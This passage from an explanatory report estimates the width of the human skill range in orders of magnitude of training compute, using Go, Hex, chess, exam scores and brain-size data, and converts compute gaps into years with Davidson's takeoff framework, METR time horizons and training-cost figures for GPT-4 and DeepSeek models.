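- 40 hours / 15 hours = 2.67 times the compute, or 0.43 OOMs
- 4000 − 2400 = 1,600 Elo points
- 1,600 / 0.43 = about 3,750 Elo points per OOM

A slope of 3,750 points per order of magnitude of compute is more than seven times Jones's slope and 17 times the slope in Connect Four. At that rate, matching the best human chess player would take only 3.6 times more compute than matching a beginner.

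The published milestones support the figure's rough size. *truth from zero*, the blog post about AlphaZero, puts the final AlphaGo Zero, rated 5,185, more than 1,500 points above the best humans. The best human was therefore below about 3,700, which makes Greenblatt's 4,000 a generous upper end. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* rates AlphaGo Lee at 3,739, a level AlphaGo Zero passed at 36 hours. Going from 2,400 at hour 15 to 3,739 at hour 36 gives about 3,500 points per OOM.

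Neither calculation starts from a novice. DeepMind (2017) put Crazy Stone, a Go program from before AlphaGo, at about 1900 on its scale, 500 points below the level AlphaGo Zero had reached by hour 15.

The same run gives a rough estimate for the whole range. Silver and colleagues described a game that AlphaGo Zero played against itself at hour 3 as focused on capturing stones, "much like a human beginner". If that was the novice level, the program went from novice to above the best human between hours 3 and 36, which is 12 times as much training, or about 1.1 OOMs. One game's style is a poor substitute for a rating, though, and AlphaGo Zero didn't learn things in the same order as human beginners. It learned ladders, a capturing sequence that people meet in their first lessons, only much later in training.

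### Why the slopes differ so much

The ratings come from different games and use different scales. The compute needed to gain 500 points can depend on the game, the network and the search.

Self-play ratings can also exaggerate progress. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero mostly from games between successive versions of itself, with some older programs for reference. Silver and colleagues included the human matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol when they rated their finished programs, to avoid unrealistically high Elo ratings.

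*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) shows how self-play ratings can overstate a program's progress. The team rebuilt AlphaZero's method for Go at Facebook and rated their program by playing each saved version against the one before. A program's rating rises whenever it beats its predecessor, even if it has become worse against older versions. The same networks got higher ratings when the compared versions were 25,000 training steps apart than when they were 50,000 apart. A different rating method showed the program getting weaker between steps 300,000 and 400,000, a decline that didn't appear in the self-play ratings.

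Exaggerated ratings probably can't explain the whole difference. Even if AlphaGo Zero really gained only 800 points instead of 1,600, the slope would still be about 1,900 points per order of magnitude, almost four times the slope in Hex.

The fixed size of the network probably matters more. This network reached 2400 at hour 15, but a smaller one might have reached it with much less compute. Greenblatt noticed that AlphaGo Zero's 40-day version, whose network had twice as many layers, seemed to need more compute to reach both 2400 and 4000, as we would expect from the imaginary example above.

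This is also evidence against applying the size formula from Connect Four to Go. If AlphaGo Zero's network had been far too small at hour 15, doubling its depth should have brought both levels closer.

Greenblatt also warned that cuts to the learning rate can make progress look misleadingly fast, as they may have done in AlphaZero's chess run. But in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, DeepMind made the first cut after 400,000 of the 700,000 steps. If the steps took equal time, this was at about hour 41, so it can't explain the steep climb in Greenblatt's window, between hours 15 and 40.

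Greenblatt calculated that the climb covered about 1.9 standard deviations among 100,000 to a million Go players, which would be over four per order of magnitude of compute. He lowered his estimate to between two and four, partly because he thought Go programs had crossed the human range more slowly in practice and the original AlphaGo had probably improved much less steeply.

### Ten Go stones and a thousandfold larger network

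The LessWrong commenter who put about ten stones between an unusually bad trained Go player and the best one also roughly guessed that doubling a network's size is worth about one stone near AlphaZero's strength. At that rate, the gap would take ten doublings, or 1,024 times the compute, which is about three orders of magnitude.

This is the increase in network size, and training compute usually has to grow by more. A larger network needs more arithmetic for every position and more games to make full use of its size. If the 0.63 power from Connect Four held in Go, a network three OOMs larger would require about 4.8 OOMs more training compute. Language-model developers often increase network size and training data by the same factor, which here would require six OOMs more training compute.

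These numbers are surprisingly large given that the ten stones cover only people who have trained seriously. If each stone required the same increase in compute, a wider range would need still more. But the guess applies to programs near AlphaZero's strength, far above the best human, and extending it down to weak amateurs assumes that this increase is the same at every level.

### Standard deviations from exam scores

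Language models have no Elo scale running from novice to champion, but their exam scores can be compared with those of the many people who take the same exams. Greenblatt compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams where the spread of human scores is known. He converted each model's percentile to standard deviations above or below the average human and took the difference. For example, a rise from the 50th to the 84th percentile is a gain of one standard deviation.

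| Exam | GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| SAT, reading and maths | 0.5 |
| GRE, quantitative | 1.0 |
| LSAT | 1.2 |
| GRE, verbal | 1.4 |
| AP calculus | 1.9 |

The average gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 1.2 standard deviations. GPT-4 had an estimated 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, or 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude, so the gain was about one standard deviation per order of magnitude. Since these were separate models of different sizes, the comparison is closer to a frontier across models than to a learning curve within one training run.

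Results for OpenAI's later reasoning models were similar. Greenblatt found that scores on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and AIME, a maths competition, rose by about one standard deviation from o1-preview to o1 and again from o1 to o3. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and Greenblatt assumed that the step from o1-preview to o1 was also about tenfold.

The best of two million professionals is about five standard deviations above the median, so at one standard deviation per OOM, that range would span about five OOMs. Greenblatt's central figure is 1.2 standard deviations per OOM, which gives 4.2 OOMs. That figure assumes that developers also use part of each OOM to run three times as many copies at 1.25 times the speed, so a developer who cared only about skill might gain somewhat more per OOM.

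He also considered a rule based on rank, in which each OOM improves a system's rank within a profession about 20-fold, say from 2,000th to 100th. In a profession of two million people, going from the median to first place is a million-fold improvement in rank, which would take about 4.6 OOMs. He offered the rule only for the top quarter of a profession, so applying it between the median and the top quarter is an extrapolation. Near the top, he thought it more realistic than the standard-deviation rule, which predicts faster progress there than he expects.

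The exam evidence has weaknesses. GPT-4 scored close to the maximum on the verbal GRE, which could hide part of its gain. LSAT takers aren't a random sample of adults, and a standard deviation among them may represent a different amount of skill than a standard deviation among software engineers. Exams also measure the middle of the human range better than the upper end, because nobody can score above full marks.

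### Standard deviations from brain size

Greenblatt's other estimate uses the relationship between human brain size and IQ. People whose brains are one standard deviation larger, or about 12% by volume, score about 0.3 standard deviations higher on IQ tests on average. Making a brain ten times as large takes about 20 successive increases of 12%, which corresponds to 20 × 0.3 = 6 standard deviations of IQ.

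If training compute corresponds directly to brain size, each order of magnitude (OOM) of compute adds six standard deviations, and the range from median to best in a profession would be less than one OOM wide. But a network ten times larger usually also gets about ten times as much training data, so it would use a hundred times more compute, which lowers the estimate to three standard deviations per OOM. Other adjustments, such as the possibility that larger brains have more connections per cell, also lower it. His overall range was two to six.

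Making a brain larger might raise intelligence by less than the correlation suggests, because ageing shrinks brains and also lowers IQ scores in other ways, and harmful mutations could affect both brain size and intelligence. The calculation also extends a pattern among people whose brains differ by about a tenth to brains ten times as large. However, people with larger brains don't get more experience than others, whereas a developer can increase a network's training data along with its size. Greenblatt gave the estimate little weight but let it raise his central figure slightly.

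### Compute used in play

Jones also measured the trade-off between training compute and compute used in play. He tested his 9×9 Hex networks with searches of 1 to 512 positions per move, although all of them had trained with 64. He found that with ten times more training compute, a network could reach the same strength using about 15 times less compute in play.

The trade-off between training and search was linear on a logarithmic scale until the search was down to a single position. With ten times as much training, a network that had needed to search 60 positions to reach a given level could reach it by searching about four. Since tenfold training added 500 Elo points, tenfold search during play added about 425, and doubling the search added about 130.

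The result surprised Jones, who had expected the same gain in strength to take much less computing during play than during training. His explanation was that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play in every position it might meet.

Go programs seem to gain even more from search. Tian and colleagues found that doubling their finished program's search added about 200 Elo points. When the program played itself, doubling the search helped White much more than Black, whose gain shrank towards zero in the longest searches. White gets a 7.5-point bonus for moving second, which may have been hard for Black to overcome.

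Removing the search altogether makes an even larger difference. Silver and colleagues rated the fully trained AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 with five seconds of search per move and 3,055 without any. Search raised the network from slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui to far above every human.

The width of the human range is meaningful only for a stated amount of compute per move, because allowing more search can change it. The width would stay the same if each increase in search saved the same proportion of training at every skill level, since both ends of the range would then move to lower compute by the same factor. But Greenblatt thought that without search, AlphaGo Zero might have gained only about one standard deviation per OOM instead of two to four.

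### Better methods move the range

If a better training method cuts the compute needed at every skill level by the same factor, say ten, the human range shifts down by one order of magnitude (OOM) and its width in OOMs doesn't change. If it cuts compute by a larger factor at the top, the range also narrows.

For example, in Epoch AI's experiments, the same improvement in skill took 1.5 orders of magnitude more compute for the Transformer and 2.1 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's advantage grew. Nobody has placed human readers on this skill scale, so these figures don't measure a human range, but the compute needed to cross one could also differ between architectures.

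Tian and colleagues' ELF OpenGo shows how much the compute needed to reach the human range can vary, even with nearly the same method. It trained on 2,000 GPUs and became superhuman after nine days, or about 430,000 GPU-hours. An early version won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. Each GPU produced self-play games at roughly half the speed of one of AlphaGo Zero's chips, so the training was equivalent to about 216,000 AlphaGo Zero chip-hours.

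AlphaGo Zero took about 58,000 chip-hours to pass AlphaGo Lee, if it used 1,600 chips. On that assumption, ELF OpenGo needed nearly four times as much compute to become superhuman, although the two tests of superhuman play were different. That difference is about 0.6 orders of magnitude (OOMs), while AlphaGo Zero went from the level of the thousandth-best human to above the best with a 0.43 OOM increase in compute. Confusing one program's starting point with another's could produce an error larger than that 0.43 OOM gap.

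Part of the difference may come from choices that a later team could easily improve. Tian and colleagues thought about half as many training steps might have produced a similar final strength.

They also compared AlphaZero's procedure with AlphaGo Zero's by training a small network with each for 12 hours. The AlphaZero version, which didn't stop to test each new network before using it for self-play, won all 100 games between them. That suggests a lead of at least 600 Elo points. At the slope Jones found in Hex, a developer would need more than ten times the compute to gain as much without changing the procedure.

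David Wu changed both the network and the self-play procedure in his Go program KataGo so that it would need much less compute to become superhuman. As a result, KataGo crossed the human range at much lower levels of compute than ELF OpenGo. Whether the range also became narrower depends on how much compute Wu's changes saved at the beginner's end, where training already takes little.

The table lists the estimates. The chess widths come from applying each slope to the range from 800 to 2882 Elo, although none of the slopes comes from chess.

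| Source | Estimate | Method | Width it implies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | 500 Elo per OOM | Frontier over about 200 Hex networks | Chess beginner to best human: 4.2 OOMs | Small boards and simple rules, with no human players |
| Neumann and Gros | 220 Elo per OOM | Frontiers for Connect Four and Pentago | Chess beginner to best human: 9.5 OOMs | Untuned settings, and a width that is implausible for chess |
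| Greenblatt, from AlphaGo Zero's ratings | 3,750 Elo per OOM, which he adjusts to 2 to 4 standard deviations per OOM | One run, between hours 15 and 40 | Thousandth-best Go player to above the best: 0.43 OOMs | One network size, and ratings read from a graph and based largely on self-play |
| AlphaGo Zero's own games | 12 times the compute | One run, between hours 3 and 36 | Go beginner to above the best human: 1.1 OOMs | The beginner level rests on the style of one game |
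| LessWrong commenter | Twice the network size per Go stone | A rough guess for programs near AlphaZero's strength | Weak trained Go player to the best: 3 OOMs of network size, perhaps 5 to 6 of training compute | Extends a guess about superhuman programs down to amateurs |
| Greenblatt, from exams | 1 standard deviation per OOM | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 against human scores | Median to best of two million professionals: 5 OOMs | Uncertain compute figures, and exams that measure top experts poorly |
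| Greenblatt, from brains | 2 to 6 standard deviations per OOM | Correlation between brain size and IQ | Median to best of two million professionals: 0.8 to 2.5 OOMs | The correlation may not be causal, and the extrapolation is enormous |

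## How does a gap in compute become a number of years?

If a field's largest training run grows by the same factor g every year, then after t years it is g^t times as big as it was at the start. It has crossed a gap of W orders of magnitude (OOMs) when g^t equals 10^W, which gives

years to cross = W / log10(g).

The number of years is the compute gap in orders of magnitude (OOMs) divided by the OOMs developers add each year. If training runs grow tenfold a year, developers add one OOM a year, so a gap of three OOMs takes three years to cross. The gap has to be measured on a frontier curve, because measuring it on a single run usually gives too few years.

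Effective compute grows because developers spend more, chips do more arithmetic per dollar, and better methods get more out of each FLOP. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, multiplies the three together:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × software multiplier.

Because the factors multiply, their growth rates in OOMs add. The full *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example in which the gap is six OOMs, spending grows at 30% a year, and FLOP per dollar and software each grow at 40%. These rates add up to 110% a year, so the crossing takes about 13 years. The rates compound continuously, so 110% means a factor of e^1.1, or about three, each year. Treating it as ordinary annual growth, a factor of 2.1, would give nearly 19 years.

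### Three OOMs at four speeds

The table applies the formula to a human range three OOMs wide.

| How compute grows | OOMs added per year | Years to cross three OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every two years | 0.15 | 20 |
| Grows 5 times a year | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| Effective compute grows 15 times a year | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| One project raises the budget 1,000-fold | Does not apply | The length of one run |

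Doubling every two years is about the pace of Moore's law, the growth in the number of transistors on a chip. That rate suits a field where budgets stay flat and only the chips improve. Five times a year is close to the recent growth in training compute for leading AI models, which Epoch AI put at four to five times a year in 2024. The figure of 15 times comes from Greenblatt's Redwood Research essay and includes gains from better methods. Fivefold growth in raw compute and a threefold gain from software would produce it.

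The last row is a purchase, so a growth rate can't describe it. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much computing power to beat Lee Sedol as Deep Blue used to beat Kasparov. Chips had become about 100 times better in the two decades between the matches, and DeepMind used about 75 times as many processors. The better chips took 20 years to arrive, but DeepMind could decide to use more of them in an afternoon. (These figures are for playing a match. Training is a separate cost.)

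A field can make a jump like this only while its budgets are small. If the largest run so far cost $1 million, a rich company can pay for one that costs $1 billion, but nobody can then pay $1 trillion for another jump of the same size.

### A check against computer chess

Chess records go back far enough to test the formula. For programs like Deep Blue, the relevant compute is what they use to search during play, because they didn't learn from millions of games as AlphaZero did. The calculation is otherwise the same.

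Chess programs look ahead in plies, where a ply is one move by one side. In an example from Thompson and colleagues, a program that considers ten moves at each ply checks 10,000 positions to look four plies ahead and a million to look six ahead, so each extra ply takes ten times as much compute. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) estimates that an extra ply adds about 200 Elo points. Exponential growth in compute should therefore raise ratings steadily, and the best programs did improve in nearly a straight line, from about 1500 in the mid-1960s to an estimated 3200 in 2011, or roughly 37 points a year.

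Thompson and colleagues collected records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Ratings rose by 37.6 Elo points a year on average, while computing power grew by 38% a year, or 0.14 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Each tenfold increase in computing power went with 242 more Elo points, so crossing the chess range from 800 to 2882 Elo corresponds to an increase of 8.6 OOMs. At 0.14 OOMs a year, the crossing should take about 61 years, but it took 49.

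This is a weak test, because the slope of 242 comes from the same history it is supposed to predict. Programs improved in the same years as hardware, so the slope also includes some of the gains from better software. Thompson and colleagues calculate that computing power explains 88% of the variation in ratings. But they also cite a study that found a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop computer, so software must have mattered far more than the remaining 12% suggests.

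A better test uses slopes that people measured by changing only the speed of the computer:

- The Deep Blue team, planning the hardware it needed to beat Kasparov, expected 200 points from a tenfold increase in speed.
- The experiment with Stockfish 3 works out at about 209 points per tenfold increase.
- *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of ways to measure research productivity, uses a rule from the Stockfish project in which a gain of ΔE points is worth a speed-up of e^(ΔE/143). That is 99 points per doubling and 329 per tenfold increase.

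The next table converts the lowest and highest of these into years. Its last two columns also include gains from better algorithms, which Grace estimated were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware.

| Elo per tenfold speed-up | Width of the chess range | Years, hardware alone | Years, software adds half as much | Years, software adds as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10.4 OOMs | 74 | 50 | 37 |
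| 329 | 6.3 OOMs | 45 | 30 | 23 |

The Deep Blue team's slope with the smaller software gain gives 50 years, almost exactly right, but we could only have picked that combination after seeing the answer. A forecaster in 1957 with perfect knowledge of hardware growth could have predicted anything from 23 to 74 years. The formula predicts the crossing to within about a factor of two, in a field where compute grew steadily for half a century.

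Part of the error comes from using one slope for the whole range. In Braun's chess program, going from 100 to 1,000 simulations per move added 469 Elo points, going to 10,000 added another 189, and going to 100,000 added only 137 more. (The deeper searches also examined several positions at once, which may have weakened the program's play.) If older programs behaved the same way, they gained more Elo from each speed-up near beginner level than near champion level, so the upper part of the range required more OOMs per Elo point.

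### From a fifth of all tasks to all of them

Davidson used the formula for the much broader question of how long it will take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He weighted each task by what people earned from it in 2020, so that 20% is worth about $10 trillion a year. The effective FLOP gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to train the later AI than the earlier one. His best guess is four orders of magnitude, and he thinks anything from one to eight is plausible.

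If AI does not help with research, he expects effective compute to grow by about 0.7 OOMs a year at first. Developers can initially give a growing share of the world's AI chips to their largest training run, and when that share stops growing, the rate falls to about 0.4. The average is about 0.5, so four OOMs take eight years. A gap of two OOMs would take only two to three years, because developers could cross half of it by using a bigger share of the chips. Halving the gap therefore cuts the time by more than half, a result the simple formula does not give.

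A more detailed model of human investment gives 12 years. When Davidson adds the effect of AI automating part of the research, the estimate falls to five years. His simulation, which varies all the uncertain inputs, gives a median of about three years, with the middle 80% of results between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

Some of the evidence for the four OOMs comes from single domains. For Go, Davidson puts the gap between an intermediate amateur and the world's best player at about 2,800 Elo points. From the graphs in the AlphaGo Zero paper, he estimates that each doubling of training compute added 300 to 700 points. Crossing that gap would therefore take four to nine doublings, or one to three OOMs. Starting from a level at which people can earn money by playing would reduce this to between 0.5 and 1.5 OOMs.

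These slopes are steep partly because they come from training curves for networks of fixed size. Thompson and colleagues found that Go programs gained 246 points per tenfold increase in computing power, and at that rate 2,800 points would take more than 11 OOMs. Their figure comes from the historical record of programs, so it isn't a direct substitute for these slopes, but a width that could be one OOM or 11 is too uncertain to be very useful.

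For language, Davidson starts from GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI models about 2.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) apart in effective compute. He guesses that AI able to do 20% of language tasks would need two more improvements of that size to do all of them. That is five OOMs, which he lowers to four because developers have since learned to train more efficiently.

### The objection to evidence from single domains

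*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an unsigned review of Davidson's work, argues that this kind of evidence may be a category error. The reviewer was probably David Schneider-Joseph. Davidson's report credits him with suggesting the use of Hans Moravec's picture of AI as a rising tide, and the review makes the same suggestion at length.

In Moravec's picture, human abilities form a landscape and AI is water that slowly covers it. The reviewer defined the area of each piece of land as the market value of the work it represents, and its height as how hard that work is for AI compared with people, in orders of magnitude (OOMs) of compute. The gap Davidson wants to measure is the difference in height between the highest peak and the lowest valley. The distance from a weak Go player to a champion instead measures the spread of skill among people doing one task.

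The reviewer thought this mistake could push the estimate either way. Only the very best Go players can make a living from the game, so the full range of human skill may be far wider than the range that matters to the economy. But one game doesn't show how much harder some tasks are for AI than others, which could make the true gap much wider. AI had already passed every human in some domains and had barely started on others.

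Davidson does not reply directly to the argument in his report, but he accepts part of it. He uses Moravec's picture and warns that results from single domains underestimate the gap, "especially" for Go. He treats the evidence as a soft lower limit and raises his estimate from this source to about five OOMs.

That doesn't fully answer the reviewer, who also objected to averaging lower limits. If one argument shows that a gap is more than two OOMs and another shows that it is more than five, the gap is more than five. Davidson's argument based on how long AI has to train for long tasks sets a lower limit of five OOMs, though he gives that argument little weight. At 0.5 OOMs a year, five OOMs would take ten years instead of eight.

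The reviewer is right about the economy as a whole. But a width measured in one domain is still the correct input for a forecast about that domain, such as how long AI will take to go from matching a weak trained accountant to matching the best one.

### How quickly does software improve?

The formula also needs a growth rate, and the software part is very uncertain. An Epoch AI essay collected estimates ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold growth a year. Its author guesses tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

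Many estimates come from choosing a level of performance and drawing a line through the models that reached it with less and less compute. Some of these lines are based on only a handful of models, and a few give absurd rates, as high as 30,000 times a year. Other researchers fit a statistical model to compute, performance and dates together. One of these statistical models assumed that every company had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill of MIT argued that this assumption could bias the results badly in either direction, and that growth might be up to nine times slower than estimated.

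Most of the estimates also miss improvements in the training done after a model's main run. The Epoch essay describes this as a serious gap because that stage now matters so much.

The highest figures may apply only to developers who are catching up with stronger models. A LessWrong post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of 60 a year, or 44 in a rerun that left out some of the models. Developers who are catching up can use a stronger model to help train a weaker one. Epoch's essay cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and needed 3% of the compute. The first AI to pass the best human at something has no stronger AI to learn from, so its developers would probably see slower gains.

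The table shows how these rates change the time needed to cross three OOMs.

| Software gain per year | Source of the figure | Years if raw compute grows 5 times a year | Years if raw compute stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | Lowest in Epoch's survey | 4.1 | 72 |
| 2.2 times | Experiments with Transformers and LSTMs, extended to 10^23 FLOP | 2.9 | 8.6 |
| 10 times | Best guess in Epoch's essay | 1.8 | 3.0 |
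| 60 times | LessWrong post on catching up | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 300 times | Highest in Epoch's survey | 0.9 | 1.2 |

As long as raw compute grows fivefold a year, the lowest and highest estimates give numbers of years that differ by less than a factor of five. If raw compute stopped growing, the number could be anything from a year to a lifetime.

The last column may also be misleading, because some software gains arrive only when runs get bigger. Davidson's reviewer made this point with published results for the Transformer and the older LSTM design, which fit the formula

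LSTM compute / C = (Transformer compute / C)^1.18,

where C is 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP, the compute at which the two designs do equally well. A Transformer run of 10^24 FLOP would match an LSTM run about ten times as large. At 10^36 FLOP, the factor would be about 1,400. A developer who scaled up Transformers by 12 OOMs would gain about 14 OOMs as measured in LSTM compute, without inventing anything new. That is a very long extrapolation, but it suggests that adding a fixed software rate to a hardware rate can be wrong even if both rates are correct.

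The same reviewer thought that a new trick, such as a better way to have models reason in steps, might let AI cross the rest of the gap within a few years. The reviewer expected this to make the transition much faster than Davidson's model predicts, because the model can only represent software progress as a smooth gain in efficiency.

### What a "year of progress" assumes

Forecasters sometimes use years instead of OOMs and say that AI will make "five years of progress" in one year. Greenblatt uses this to mean the improvement that five more years would have brought if compute and research labour had kept growing as they had been. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, that is about six OOMs. If compute and labour stopped growing, the same improvement would take longer than five years.

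The number of OOMs in a year of progress therefore depends on the field and the period. Computer chess hardware grew by 0.14 OOMs a year, so a gap of three OOMs would equal about 21 years of chess progress. On Greenblatt's figure for recent AI, the same gap would equal 2.5 years.

The unit also misleads when the pace has already changed. Greenblatt imagines AI going from the level of a median employee at an AI company to full automation of its research during 2027, while AI progress is three times as fast as before. The crossing takes one calendar year but covers three years of progress at the old rate. If the automated company then makes five years of progress in a year, it covers 5/3, or about 1.7, more gaps of that size. A forecaster who ignored the earlier speed-up would count the gap as one year of progress and expect five.

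### Task length and training compute

For language models, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a time horizon, which is the length of software task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a human. The time horizon doesn't show where a model stands between a beginner and an expert, but researchers have compared it with training compute more directly than they have most measures of skill.

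A forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, combined METR's figures with Epoch's compute estimates. Across all the models, ten times as much compute went with tasks five times as long. But newer models also had better methods, and the post couldn't separate their effect from that of compute. For example, Qwen2 72B used about as much compute as GPT-3.5 but could do much longer tasks. Among GPT models alone, the factor was 3.2, based on four data points.

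In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tried to hold training methods fixed by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family were trained in nearly the same way. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with compute over about four orders of magnitude. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much effective compute gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and the comparison covers only two families.

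This allows another check of the formula. At Greenblatt's 1.2 OOMs a year, with a slope of 0.45, the horizon should double about every 6.8 months. METR found that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The agreement is encouraging, though Greenblatt's rate is only a rough estimate.

Whitfill and colleagues mainly studied what happens if compute grows more slowly. In their model, software progress depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments, so software slows down when compute does. In the long run, software and compute grow in proportion, and halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

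In the three-OOM example, the crossing time depends heavily on whether software progress slows when compute growth does. Suppose effective compute grows 15-fold a year, from fivefold growth in raw compute and threefold gains in software. If only raw compute growth slowed to half its rate in OOMs, the crossing would take 3.6 years instead of 2.5. If the rate of software progress also halved, it would take 5.1 years.

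Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its own computing budget in their forecast, which imply that growth in that budget will slow after about 2028. A model that can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins. If the flattening for the largest models is real, a one-week horizon would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

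Davidson's model implies the opposite, because AI that automates research makes software and hardware improve faster as the gap closes. Whitfill and colleagues rule this out by assuming that only compute limits software progress. They also tested a version in which the number of researchers matters, and halving compute growth still cut horizon growth by about 45%. But the researchers in that version are human, and their numbers grow slowly. If AI could do the research, labour might grow much faster than compute.

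METR's more recent results show faster growth than the trend behind this forecast. Its *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and other estimates later in the year were around four months. With a slope of 0.45, even a four-month doubling time would require effective compute to grow about 100-fold a year. If raw compute grew fivefold, software would have to improve about 20-fold, which is within the range Epoch's essay describes as plausible but far above the 3.5-fold a year that Whitfill and colleagues estimated.

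The other possibility is that the slope has changed. A commenter on the forum post expected this to happen once developers spent as much compute on reinforcement learning as on the main run. We could then learn little from earlier trends about how much a further OOM is worth.

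## Should a gain be priced by its final run or by everything spent to reach it?

The growth rates used to convert a compute gap into years usually describe a field's largest training runs, and developers often give a model's cost as the price of a single run. But most of their computing goes to other work. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, and that only a tenth of it paid for the runs that produced released models. The price of the final run is roughly what a rival would pay to repeat a known result, but it is a poor guide to what the result cost the first time.

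### Four kinds of cost for GPT-4

A developer pays for the final run, for the project's other runs and experiments, for the earlier systems the new one builds on, and for staff and hardware. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated most of these costs for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

| Cost | Estimate for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Final run: value the chips lost, plus energy | $40 million |
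| All the project's runs, including experiments and failed attempts: value the chips lost | $90 million |
| Earlier system: the same cost for GPT-3 | $4 million |
| Research staff | Roughly $45–95 million |
| Buying the hardware | $800 million |

The staff row is calculated from the cost shares that Cottier and colleagues found across four large models. Hardware made up 47% to 64% of total development cost, staff 29% to 49%, and energy 2% to 6%. When they left out employee equity, the staff share fell to between 19% and 33%.

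These rows can't be added into one total, because the $90 million already includes the chips' loss of value during the final run, and the chips that cost $800 million kept most of their value afterwards. The $800 million matters to a company deciding whether it can afford to compete.

All of these figures are rough. Cottier and colleagues thought their estimates for final runs on GPUs were accurate to within a factor of three or four, and they left out data-centre buildings and the cost of acquiring training data. Renting chips costs about twice as much, on average, as depreciation on owned chips, so "the cost of the final run" can mean two quite different amounts for the same run.

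### What DeepSeek's $5.576 million covers

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, the language model from the MLPerf tests, in December 2024. Its researchers set out the cost in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024):

- 2,664,000 GPU-hours for the main training run, on 14.8 trillion tokens
- 119,000 GPU-hours to extend the length of text the model can handle at once
- 5,000 GPU-hours for the further training that follows the main run

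That makes 2,788,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chip. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the total is $5.576 million. The main run took about 54 days on 2,048 chips.

The researchers wrote that this total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a system to see how much that part contributes. The total also leaves out salaries, and it prices chips as if DeepSeek could rent them by the hour and return them afterward. Renting 2,048 chips for a whole year at $2 an hour each would cost about $36 million.

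Some of the excluded research is why the run was so cheap. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. DeepSeek had developed its version of this design, and a way to reduce the memory needed to generate text, in papers published earlier in 2024.

The reported GPU-hours look right. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas to a model of this size and gets 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 2.5 million GPU-hours, within about 10% of the reported figure. Its dollar estimate is lower, at $2.9 million, because it assumes a lower price per hour. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that Apertus-70B, an open model that uses all of its 70 billion weights for every token, took about 6 million GPU-hours on a similar amount of text.

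The $5.6 million figure became famous in January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. On 27 January, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether AI companies would still need so many chips. Many commentators compared the $5.6 million, which covered one training run, with the billions that American companies were spending in a year on everything they did.

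A fairer comparison is with another final run. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, puts the $5.6 million beside estimates of $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4. If renting GPT-4's chips would have cost twice the $40 million above, as it did for the average model, the V3 run was about 14 times cheaper. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, 28 months before the release of V3, so the price fell about threefold a year. Published estimates of yearly gains from software alone are often higher than that. (V3 was probably the stronger model, so the true fall was somewhat faster.)

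At the end of January 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. That is nearly 290 times the cost of the V3 run, but the same servers also ran DeepSeek's experiments, its other models and its chatbot.

### Cheap models built on expensive ones

DeepSeek's researchers reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that training R1 cost $294,000, or 147,000 GPU-hours at the same $2 an hour. But R1 is V3 with additional reinforcement learning, so a developer starting from nothing would have to pay for both runs. Together they cost about $5.9 million, and R1's own training is a twentieth of that.

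Another Chinese company, MiniMax, built its reasoning model M1 in a similar way. It took an existing model, trained it on a further 7.5 trillion tokens, and then applied reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 H800 chips and cost $0.53 million, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM*. At DeepSeek-V3's rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, the earlier training would have cost about $2.7 million, five times as much.

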